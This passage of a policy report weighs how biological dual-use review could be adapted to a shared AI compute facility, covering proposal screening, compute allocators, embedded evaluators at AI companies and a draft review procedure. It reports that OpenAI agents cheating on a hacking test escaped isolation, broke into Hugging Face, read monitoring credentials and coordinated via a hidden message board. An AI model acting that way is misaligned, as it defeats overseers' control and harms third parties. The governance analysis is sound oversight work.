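AI could help most with screening, which involves many easy decisions. If proposals were like the preprints in Sharma and colleagues' study, fully reviewing the roughly 50 that were flagged would take about 100 person-days instead of 1,030. But nobody knows how many hazardous papers the keyword search and the AI model missed. An applicant who knows the keywords can also easily avoid them.

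The model's scores also varied from run to run, so the same proposal might be flagged in one run and pass in the next. A funder could run the model three times and flag any proposal that at least one run flagged. If each run caught 80% of hazards and the runs made independent mistakes, the three together would catch 99%. But false alarms would rise from 5% to 14%, and full review would take nearly 2,900 person-days. The gain in hazards caught would also be smaller than this, because a model that gets an experiment wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

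A safer use of AI would be to choose which negative attestations to audit, while people continue to screen every proposal. An AI system that ranked the statements by risk would only have to do better than a random draw. If the riskiest 5% on its list contained half of the false statements, auditing those 474 would find two of the four hazards with a fifth as many audits as the 25% random audit. The funder would still need a small random sample to find out what the AI system missed.

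RAND's proposed criteria would make it easier to compare AI systems with human experts. The false alarm rate is easy to measure because reviewers see every flag, but the catch rate is harder because nobody noticed the missed hazards. To measure it, specialists could write realistic hazardous proposals and mix them in with the genuine ones without telling the human or AI screeners. About 60 such proposals would be enough to estimate an 80% catch rate to within ten percentage points.

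## What review do AI projects and compute allocators already use?

Public programmes in Europe, the United States and Britain already give researchers and companies time on large AI computers. Their reviewers read requests much like those a shared compute facility would receive, but the published criteria mostly cover whether a project is feasible and needs the machines. Reviewers who assess whether an AI project could harm society usually work elsewhere: on a grant panel at Stanford, at a large conference, on committees at German universities and, since autumn 2026, inside two leading AI companies.

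### Who gets time on public AI computers

EuroHPC, through which the EU and other European countries buy supercomputers together, is the closest thing to an international shared facility. According to EuroHPC JU, applicants from 44 countries and territories can use the EU's share of time on its older machines. Its AI Factories are centres that offer computing time and expert help to companies and scientists.

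Companies can apply for free computing time in three ways, according to a slide deck from the ADR Association (2025), a European group for AI, data and robotics. Beginners can get a small amount through the "Playground" and experienced users a medium amount through the "Fast Lane", both first come, first served. Projects that need a lot of computing time compete for "Large Scale" access, and evaluators choose among them after each deadline. Winners of certain EU start-up awards skip the evaluation and get priority.

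The amount of computing therefore largely determines how closely anyone looks at a request. This is a sensible way to share scarce machines but, like a compute cap, it is a poor guide to danger. Users' general duties are also light. They must acknowledge the programme in their publications, help publicize it and report on the project afterwards. None of these duties concerns misuse or military use, although each call can add conditions. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) has "a focus on ethical" AI, but a reviewer would still need a rule for what to refuse.

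The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot gives researchers computing time, data and models. In a 2024 call, it listed six criteria: fit with the theme, readiness, technical feasibility, need for advanced computing, the team's experience and the estimated resources. None of them covers what someone else could do with the results.

A newer call, in ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, from the computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, rejects requests that give a personal email address, which is a basic identity check. Its focus areas include training scholars to use AI responsibly and creating open-source foundation models, which are large models that other people can download and adapt. A check on misuse would matter most for projects that create such models, because a release is permanent.

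Applicants to the Innovator route of the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) review each other's proposals. Each reads and rates about five. This unusual arrangement addresses the shortage of reviewers because their number grows with the number of applications, and it requires no outside panel. UKRI, the public body that funds most British research, introduced it as a trial (UKRI, 2025). UKRI's *AIRR DPR guidance* (2026) advises reviewers to write at least 250 words, which applicants see unedited but without the reviewer's name.

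Applicants who review each other's proposals might also spot dangerous projects, because they know the field and each proposal gets several readers. If each of five reviewers had a 30% chance of noticing a hazard, and they judged independently, at least one would notice it 83% of the time. But if each also wrongly flagged 2% of harmless proposals, nearly 10% of harmless proposals would get a flag, and someone else would have to check those. Rivals also have a reason to exaggerate the risks. An applicant might learn how to misuse the work from a reviewer's unedited comments, so reviewers would need a separate, confidential channel for safety concerns.

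Rules for applicants can't show whether an allocator has ever refused a project over possible misuse. A reviewer worried about misuse might give the project a low mark for feasibility, and the official reason for refusal would then not be the real one. Allocators could clear this up by publishing how many requests they refuse and why, as the Federal Select Agent Program publishes its approvals and denials.

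### Stanford's grants and the NeurIPS conference

Researchers who applied for grants from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI could not receive the money until they had completed an Ethics and Society Review. They wrote a statement describing the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of faculty members from several disciplines then discussed the statement with them and could ask for changes.

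Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who helped design the review, evaluated its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. The panel considered 41 proposals, went back to the researchers on 16, and eventually cleared all 41. Its most common concerns included dual use, harm to minority groups, and unrepresentative data. All 26 researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the review again, and 15 (58%) said it had influenced the design of their project.

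These results are encouraging but limited. The sample was small, so the true share of researchers whose projects changed could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also judging a panel that had controlled their funding, and there was no comparison group. The panel cleared every project, but as with the biosafety committees, that doesn't prove the review was weak. Independent experts could check by comparing the statements from before and after the panel's requests. The university later extended the review to grants in other fields.

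NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, reviews research after it is finished. In 2020 its organizers required every author to include a statement on their work's broader impact. Ordinary referees could flag a paper, and ethics specialists then advised the programme chairs, who made the final decision. The chairs rejected only a few papers on ethical grounds that year. In 2021 the organizers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that includes questions about harmful uses, and kept the ethics reviewers.

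Like a journal, a conference reviews work only after it is done, and often after the authors have posted it online. The checklist could still influence what researchers do next, but an author filling it in days before a deadline has little reason to rethink a finished project.

### Germany's committees on security-relevant research

Germany has tried to cover every discipline with one kind of committee. After the H5N1 dispute, the German Ethics Council recommended a law and a national commission for dual-use research in the life sciences. The country's main research funder (the DFG) and its national academy of sciences (the Leopoldina) preferred to leave the matter to scientists. In *Scientific Freedom and Scientific Responsibility* (2014, updated in 2022), they recommended that research institutions set up their own ethics committees for security-relevant research. A joint committee of the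 two bodies supports them.

A researcher who is worried about a project can bring it to the local committee, whether the work is in virology, engineering, computer science or the social sciences. Members consider whether someone could directly misuse the results to harm, for example, people's lives, freedom or the environment. They advise the researcher, who generally remains responsible for the decision. The DFG also expects grant applicants to address serious security risks in their proposals.

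The committees' broad remit is useful for AI because they can review a project even if it involves no pathogen. But they may still see few AI projects. A voluntary system depends on researchers recognizing a risk and wanting advice about it, so it probably works best for conscientious people with difficult cases. It would do little about an applicant who meant to hide a model's purpose. A small university may also have nobody on its committee who understands both machine learning and weapons.

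### Jordan's committee and Brenneis's early checks

The most direct attempt to adapt biological review to AI is *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) by Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech. Jordan compares the committees that oversee research on human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA. She concludes that the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) may be the best model because it deals with the most uncertain science. Her committee would have at least seven human members, including one from outside the institution.

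Researchers would make a dual-use declaration and describe the system they planned to build, its cybersecurity, whether it would connect to a network, and how they would share the results. Jordan limits the committee to the risks of particular projects, so it would not criticize research methods or debate the value of AI in general.

She also sorts AI systems into four risk groups, like those for microbes:

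| Group | Expected harm to people or animals | Jordan's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A game that adjusts to the player's performance |
| 2 | Limited, if people fail to take precautions or correct problems in time | Autocorrect, or diagnostic software that weakens doctors' own skills |
| 3 | Significant, so developers should work on countermeasures at the same time | An AI system that forms an emotional bond with its user |
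| 4 | Irreparable, with countermeasures a distant prospect | A superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control |

Researchers would only have to notify the committee of work in group 1 but would need its approval before starting work in group 2. A federal committee would also review the most serious projects, including any plan to deploy a system without a reliable way to correct it or switch it off. Teaching demonstrations on isolated systems would be exempt.

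Jordan also wants to adopt features from other fields, namely a public register of projects, like those for clinical trials, and formal assurances that institutions will follow the rules. She suggests that AI systems might eventually help review AI research, and that one committee member should speak for the interests of AI systems as they become more capable.

The design would be easy to administer, but the groups don't match the risks that matter most at a shared compute facility. They are based mainly on how much a system might weaken human judgement or independence. A model that designs toxins might do neither, so only the separate dual-use declaration would catch it. Group 3 also appears at three levels of review, which leaves the committee to decide how much scrutiny a project needs. Jordan did not test the groups on real proposals.

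While Jordan was writing, NIH was replacing the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, her model for the federal tier. She doubted that a single federal commission could handle every AI project, so she left the first review to local committees. This leads to disputes over who is responsible when a committee approves something harmful. She also left open whether an international body should set the standards.

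In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (2025), Andreas Brenneis puts more weight on what researchers do before a committee meets. He argues that measures should start early in a project because AI is hard to govern later. He recommends assessing risks at the outset, using checklists, and pre-registration, in which researchers put their plan on record before they begin. Research ethics committees would then consider dual use, with procedures tailored to AI and some lessons from medical ethics committees.

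Pre-registration is probably the most useful of these ideas for an operator. If a team records which model it will train, on what data and for what purpose, an auditor can compare the plan with what the team did. A checklist alone gives the auditor much less to check, and both methods start with the researcher's own account.

### How AI companies review a release

AI companies review their own models before release. OpenAI staff test models under the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks. Outside teams have also tested early versions since GPT-4. According to OpenAI, the outside tests of GPT-5 covered offensive hacking, deception, attempts to subvert oversight, the ability to work alone for long periods and the planning of laboratory experiments.

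The company decides what to do with the results. It can make the model refuse certain requests, fix a problem and test again, or postpone the release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this cycle but also quotes researchers who doubt how much the tests can predict. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said results may reveal little outside a test's specific settings.

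Reviewers who test a finished model have something to examine, but by then the developer has already used the compute and may have used the model internally. A reviewer of a compute request would have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood. They had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered "significantly worse" than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

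On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic moved first, naming the consultancy Accenture as its partner for embedded evaluation on 18 September (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic would also fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other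 significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although the companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Its requirements for evaluators include independence, so they should, for example, hold no shares in the company.

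OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations, each with a different task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
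| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), then its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

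Several critics think this falls short of Altman's promise, and the terms support that view. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work.

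Assessors' access to employees is a particular problem. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

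Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Whoever is right, other staff could reasonably decide it is safer to stay quiet. A biosafety committee would struggle too if laboratory workers needed their employer's permission to speak to it.

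### Who controls what the evaluators publish

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed this as a general description, saying that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

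Under the terms Apollo published, OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Readers will therefore know roughly what kinds of information are missing.

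Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present the more detailed estimates in its 5 November report on the company's AI progress, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, in a project that began before the embedded programme. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI.

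Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The second concern is an information hazard and deserves to be taken seriously, but outsiders can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for which reason. Someone other than the company would have to read the full text to check.

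Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the organization that controls the company. The published terms do not let Transluce delay a training run or a release, so its findings are only advisory. The old HHS panel could also only advise, but the funding agency had to report its decision back. The published terms put no similar duty on OpenAI.

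## Which parts of biological review fit AI workloads, and which do not?

The evaluators now working inside AI companies can report what they find, but they can't refuse a training run. A committee at a shared compute facility could refuse one, so its powers would be closer to those of an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). Of the seven important differences between the work it would review and laboratory biology, five make review harder, one makes it easier, and one, the facility's near-monopoly on large-scale computing, does both. These conclusions are drawn from precedent.

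### The same code can serve different ends

When a laboratory applies to work with a dangerous virus, an IBC can learn a lot from the virus's name. A reviewer can learn much less from the code for a training run. A typical script adjusts a model until it gets better at predicting the contents of a set of files, and it works equally well on medical textbooks and on manuals for attacking a power grid. What the model learns depends mostly on the data, the model the developer started from and, in reinforcement learning, what the developer rewards. This makes AI review harder, because a reviewer who reads only the code and a statement of purpose could easily approve a dangerous job.

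Reviewers may not be able to judge an AI workload even from its data. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that the AI tools that speed up drug discovery could also reduce the expertise, time and money needed to make biological weapons. A drug company can use a model that predicts toxicity to rule out poisonous molecules, but someone else could use it to find them. Reviewers of such a model would need to know what the applicant wants it for, who will have access to it and whether anyone can download it.

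The operator could record much of what reviewers need. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). The sample entries also list the type of work, the user, the model and the data. The database is meant to measure how much compute goes into making models more capable, not to find dangerous jobs, but a reviewer could use the same records to notice that a job registered as an evaluation was reading a training set.

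### There is no list of dangerous agents

AI has no agreed list of dangerous data or models like the list of 15 agents in the old DURC policies, so reviewers would have to predict what a job will produce, which makes review harder. The 2026 policy dropped the list for biologists, so this difference between the two fields is now smaller.

Reviewers of AI training runs would not have to rely entirely on forecasts. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints, and a committee could require tests at each one before letting the run continue, though the tests might miss an ability. A virologist can't test a half-made virus to see how dangerous the finished one would be.

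A committee would still need a rule for borderline jobs. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that when Anthropic measured how much of its AI research computing went to safety, it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. By that measure, safety received about 6% in a sample week in July. A committee could similarly give unclear jobs the stricter review. Applicants would then have a reason to describe their jobs clearly, but also to learn which descriptions pass.

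### What the 2026 policy exempts

The July 2026 policy does not cover most computational biology unless a proposal includes plans to make the resulting agent. A researcher can therefore train a model on pathogen data and use it to design a new form of a virus without falling under the policy, if they don't plan to make the virus.

The policy describes computational work as "not prohibited", but this does not exempt it from review. Federally funded institutions must still check all their life sciences research, and the U.S. government counts bioinformatics as life sciences, so a researcher may have to sign an attestation for a computational project. But the definitions describe research "with a biological agent", and a purely computational project has no agent, so the researcher can usually attest truthfully that it needs no special review.

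This leaves out model training, the release of the model's weights and the design itself. It also misses cases where one person publishes a design and another builds it with private money.

There is a reasonable argument for the exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works, and many may not. Review at the laboratory stage focuses on the step where a physical danger first appears and lets harmless modelling go ahead without paperwork.

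But the argument depends on good checks at the laboratory stage. A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids from certified suppliers, which verify the customer and the sequence. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI design tools. The Belfer Center points out that DNA screening does not bind the whole private market. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would not detect.

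American biosecurity policy mostly exempts computational work from review. A compute facility could not copy that exemption, because every job it runs is computational. It also could not always rely on a later check. A toxin designed by a model is harmless until someone makes it, but a model that breaks into computers can do harm without any laboratory stage. The committee would therefore have to review the computational work itself.

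### Runs start in hours, and AI agents launch them

An experiment with animals can take months to set up, while a developer can start a computing job in minutes. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help, now do much of this work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

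Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the software checked more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total and almost 700 a day. A second system examines records of what the agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

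If the billion decisions had been spread evenly, each agent would have made one about every 80 seconds. Most of these decisions were probably too small to count as workloads, so a shared facility would receive far fewer requests for review. Still, an ordinary research funder's caseload can already strain its reviewers, and no committee of people could keep up with even a small fraction of this activity.

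This is the biggest obstacle to copying an IBC directly. The committee could avoid it by approving a project instead of each job. The approval would name the starting models, the data, the total computing time and who may use the results, and software would check every job against these terms. The University at Albany's IBC already treats changes to experiments in a similar way. At the facility, an agent could repeatedly rerun a job with different settings, but a new dataset would go back to the committee. A project-wide limit on computing time would also make it harder to split a forbidden training run into small jobs.

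The drawback is that software alone would then screen most jobs. Anthropic's block rate can't show how well its software works, because nobody outside the company knows how many of the other billion decisions the software should have blocked. The operator would need to plant some jobs that break the terms and count how many the software catches. A named person should also sign for each project, since an attestation means little if only an AI agent knows what the job will do.

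### Outputs can be copied

A laboratory can destroy its samples of a dangerous strain, but nobody can recall a model once others have its weights. This makes AI review harder, because a mistake may be permanent. Restrictions may also delay access only briefly. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that models anyone can download lagged the best closed models by four months. Under a global cap on computing power, the lag would probably be longer, since developers would have less of it to catch up.

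However, the weights would start out on the facility's own machines, and the operator could keep them there while users sent the model questions and received answers. Limits on outgoing data would make theft slower. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry a great deal of text to users.

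Keeping the weights inside has drawbacks. A company may not want its model on machines that its competitors help to govern, and a university may need the weights to check someone else's results. It also offers incomplete protection, because a user can train a second model to imitate the first one's answers. The decision to release a model would therefore deserve a separate review. That review would resemble a journal's biosecurity check, except that users of a sealed model would have no copy to post, whereas researchers can publish a rejected paper elsewhere.

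### The operator can meter, log and stop a job

Monitoring approved work is the clearest way in which AI review would be easier than biological review. After an IBC approves an experiment, it depends heavily on the researcher to follow the protocol and report any surprises. A compute operator doesn't have to wait for the user to report a problem. It knows which chips each job uses and for how long, and it can record the data going in and out and end the job. Stopping a job is also less disruptive than stopping an experiment. A training run can usually resume from its last checkpoint after a day's pause, but a biologist who leaves infected cells for a day may have to start again.

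Logs can be misleading, however. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies under pressure would look for loopholes. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. At a facility with 100,000 chips, that would be equivalent to misclassifying the work of 6,000 chips, which is 375 times the 16 that one treaty proposal would allow at an unmonitored site. The estimate is for companies that report on their own computing. An operator that kept the logs itself might do better, since its users would have fewer chances to alter them.

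### What the Hugging Face incident adds

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on cybersecurity evaluations, which test whether models can find and exploit security flaws. If OpenAI had needed a committee's approval, its application would have described a sensible safety test, and most reviewers would probably have approved it.

The models then acted in ways that had little to do with that description. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The company called these actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's investigation found about 700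 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days.

Approving a job's purpose doesn't settle what the job will do. Biology has the same problem, as when a project to develop a mouse contraceptive unexpectedly produced a more lethal mousepox virus. But unlike a virus, an AI agent may try to get around the facility's controls to finish its task, so the committee would have to review the containment as carefully as the purpose.

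Better monitoring would not have been enough, because OpenAI already had warnings and the power to end the runs but did not use that power in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that led responders to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

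The agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. An operator that relies on logs to monitor jobs would have to prevent those jobs from accessing the logging system.

A rule written in advance could take the decision to pause work away from tired staff. EcoHealth Alliance's grant had such a rule for its hybrid viruses, but NIH did not promptly check the results against it. A compute facility could automate the check, pausing a job whenever it tried to reach a system outside the approved plan. Someone with no stake in the project would then decide whether the job could restart. Users would soon stop supporting a rule that paused jobs over trivial errors, so the operator could reserve automatic pauses for serious signs, such as unexpected internet access, and log the rest.

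Reviewers would also need to know a model's training history. OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded agents for achieving their goals by unintended means, which may have reinforced the behaviour. A committee that looked only at the evaluation would have missed this possible cause in an earlier training run.

The incident involved advanced models running with reduced safeguards, but many jobs at a shared facility would be much less risky. A small model that classifies medical images, for example, is unlikely to attack anything. However, a cap on training would not stop users from running capable models that already exist. The facility would also probably host safety tests like OpenAI's.

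### Private money and the cost of a wrong refusal

The 2026 policy does little about privately funded research. Universities that receive federal life sciences funds must report their privately funded dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research every year, but they need not end it. Organizations with no federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need new legislation to stop all such research. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a working group will consider further rules, including some for private research.

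The National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018) describes a workshop where one participant complained that companies have no duty to publish, so some of their research becomes visible only through intellectual property such as patents. Others replied that many companies had adopted voluntary measures. That is true but not very reassuring, because the companies that volunteer are probably not the ones to worry about.

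Under an effective cap, a shared facility would avoid much of the problem, because everyone who needed large-scale computing would have to apply, whoever was paying. Small jobs would still escape review. A group with a downloaded model and a permitted set of chips could do a dangerous fine-tuning job without asking the committee. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their peak speed could do that in about 15 hours.

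The committee's mistakes would matter more for larger jobs, because refused applicants would have more trouble finding computing time elsewhere. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for AI progress and says it may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. Suppose a committee refuses 100 projects, of which 80 are harmless and 20 are dangerous. If half of the refused applicants can find computing time elsewhere, the refusals prevent 40 harmless projects and 10 dangerous ones. If only 5% can, the refusals prevent 76 harmless projects and 19 dangerous ones.

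Both numbers rise by the same proportion, so the committee has no reason to become more lenient or more strict. But it has a reason to put more resources into getting decisions right, because each mistake does almost twice as much harm. An appeal to different reviewers would be worth more here than in biology, where a refused applicant can try another funder.

The committee could also refuse fewer projects by approving some with conditions. Allen Segal of ASM, the microbiologists' society, made a similar argument about the 2026 policy, telling CIDRAP that the United States should invest in facilities and training so that researchers can work safely, instead of risking a ban on useful research. A compute facility could let a doubtful project run on isolated machines, with the weights kept inside. This would cost the operator more, but it would preserve some of the benefit of projects that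 would otherwise be refused.

### Member states distrust one another

American policy deals with distrust partly by excluding certain countries, institutions and people. Federal agencies may not fund life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. The exemption for computational work does not apply to these "entities of concern". Wain-Hobson noted in his commentary that the policy did not name the countries. Officials had until 17 November 2026 to draw up the list, and they need to publish it only "as appropriate".

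An international facility could not work this way, because some of the states on one member's list would be members too. Excluding them would give them a strong reason to leave the agreement and build their own data centres. The American rule could also prevent American biologists from using federal money to run even harmless jobs at the facility if it were in a listed country.

Lists of distrusted organizations can also be wrong. In June 2026 the US Department of War added WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese research and manufacturing contractor for drug firms, to a separate list of Chinese military companies. Its justification was one sentence long. A court blocked the listing in August after finding each of the reasons deficient, according to the National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*. The department's evidence included a 5.32% stake supposedly held by a state aviation company's fund. In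 fact, WuXi AppTec made up 5.32% of the fund's portfolio, and the fund owned closer to 0.001% of the company. Customers had already cancelled contracts within weeks of the listing. The department has since removed the company but may list it again, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

If a shared facility wants to suspend a user on security grounds, it should first give its reasons and hear a reply, unless the danger is immediate. Nationality is a poor substitute for evidence about intent. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its safeguards, including blocks on users in certain regions. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic described these people as "working scientists" and did not claim they meant harm.

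Distrust would extend to the reviewers as well as the applicants. To judge a training run, reviewers may need details that would help a rival build a better model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard such disclosure is even when both sides cooperate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Rival governments would be even warier of letting each other's nominees read their applications.

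Under that arrangement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. A similar rule would suit a shared facility. A committee could promise applicants confidentiality but publish the number of decisions that rested on evidence some members had not seen. It could also let the operator's technical staff read the full application and give members a shorter version, though the members would have to trust the staff.

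Biology has no international model to copy. The legal scholar Alta Charo told the 2018 workshop that no single international institution had both the mandate and the capacity to oversee dual-use biotechnology. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no formal mechanism for verifying compliance. Another participant suggested lighter scrutiny for organizations with a record of high standards, similar to the treatment of trusted exporters. States would argue about who deserved lighter scrutiny, but the facility could base that decision on each user's logged record instead of its nationality.

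### What carries over, what needs changing and what fails

| Part of biological review | Verdict | At a shared compute facility |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before work starts | Carries over | The operator runs no job without a registered project |
| Recusal and written reasons | Carries over | Also needed when staff clear a job that software has flagged |
| Attestation by the researcher | Needs changing | A named person signs, and the operator compares the statement with the logs |
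| Committee vote on each protocol | Needs changing | The committee approves projects, and software checks each job |
| List of agents | Needs changing | A list of data and starting models settles easy cases; tests at checkpoints help with the rest |
| Laboratory containment levels | Needs changing | Levels of isolation from the internet, with limits on what may leave |
| Yearly checks and the duty to stop and report | Needs changing | Constant monitoring, with automatic pauses for serious warnings |
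| Review before publication | Needs changing | A separate decision before anyone can download the weights |
| Penalties tied to federal grants | Needs changing | Loss of computing time, after an appeal |
| Exemption for computational work | Fails | It would exempt every job |
| Ban on entities of concern | Fails | Some of them would be members |

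## How would such a committee handle sample AI computing proposals?

The committee would need a written procedure before its first proposal arrived. The table sets out an illustrative procedure that no facility uses, and its deadlines, thresholds and reviewing hours are assumptions.

| Stage | What happens | What it copies or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | A named researcher signs a statement of the project's purpose, data, starting model, outputs and computing time | Copies the attestation in US gain-of-function policy |
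| 2. Sorting | Software applies written rules, and a safety officer looks briefly at every project the rules clear | Copies the exemptions in the NIH Guidelines, but the researcher no longer decides who is exempt |
| 3. Specialist review | Two specialists read each flagged project within 10 working days | Copies the biosafety chairs who send protocols to members who know the field |
| 4. Referral | An independent seven-member board decides hard cases within 20 working days | Repairs the arrangement that let funders judge their own grants |
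| 5. Conditions | Reviewers set the level of isolation, the computing limit and who may use the results | Copies laboratory containment levels |
| 6. Checks during the run | Software compares each job with the declaration and pauses it after a serious mismatch | Repairs the EcoHealth case, in which NIH did not promptly check a limit it had set |
| 7. Fresh review | The same specialists review a change of data, model or purpose before it takes effect | Copies the modification forms of local biosafety committees |
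| 8. Audit and report | Staff who took no part in the decisions audit at least 10% of approved projects a year and publish the error rate | Repairs the 2026 US policy, which sets no minimum for audits |

Specialists can approve a project, attach conditions or refer it to the board. Only the board can refuse one, and a refused applicant can appeal to a second panel drawn from a reserve list. Jordan warned that researchers with no way to appeal may become frustrated and deliberately break the rules. The reserve list also fills empty seats if a member state delays an appointment. A project does not run while it waits for a decision.

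### What existing procedures change in the design

Supercomputing centres already sort the requests they receive, and their rules show where a simpler version of this design would go wrong.

The European routes for companies are quick. Beginners get access within two working days (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories Access Calls*), and companies that want up to 50,000 GPU-hours can get approval within four (EuroHPC JU, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). But these routes sort requests by size, and a dangerous fine-tuning job that takes 16 chips about 15 hours would use only about 1/200 of the Fast Lane maximum.

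The illustrative rules therefore look at content first. The software flags a project if it:

- trains on data about pathogens, toxins or weapons;
- alters a capable general-purpose model;
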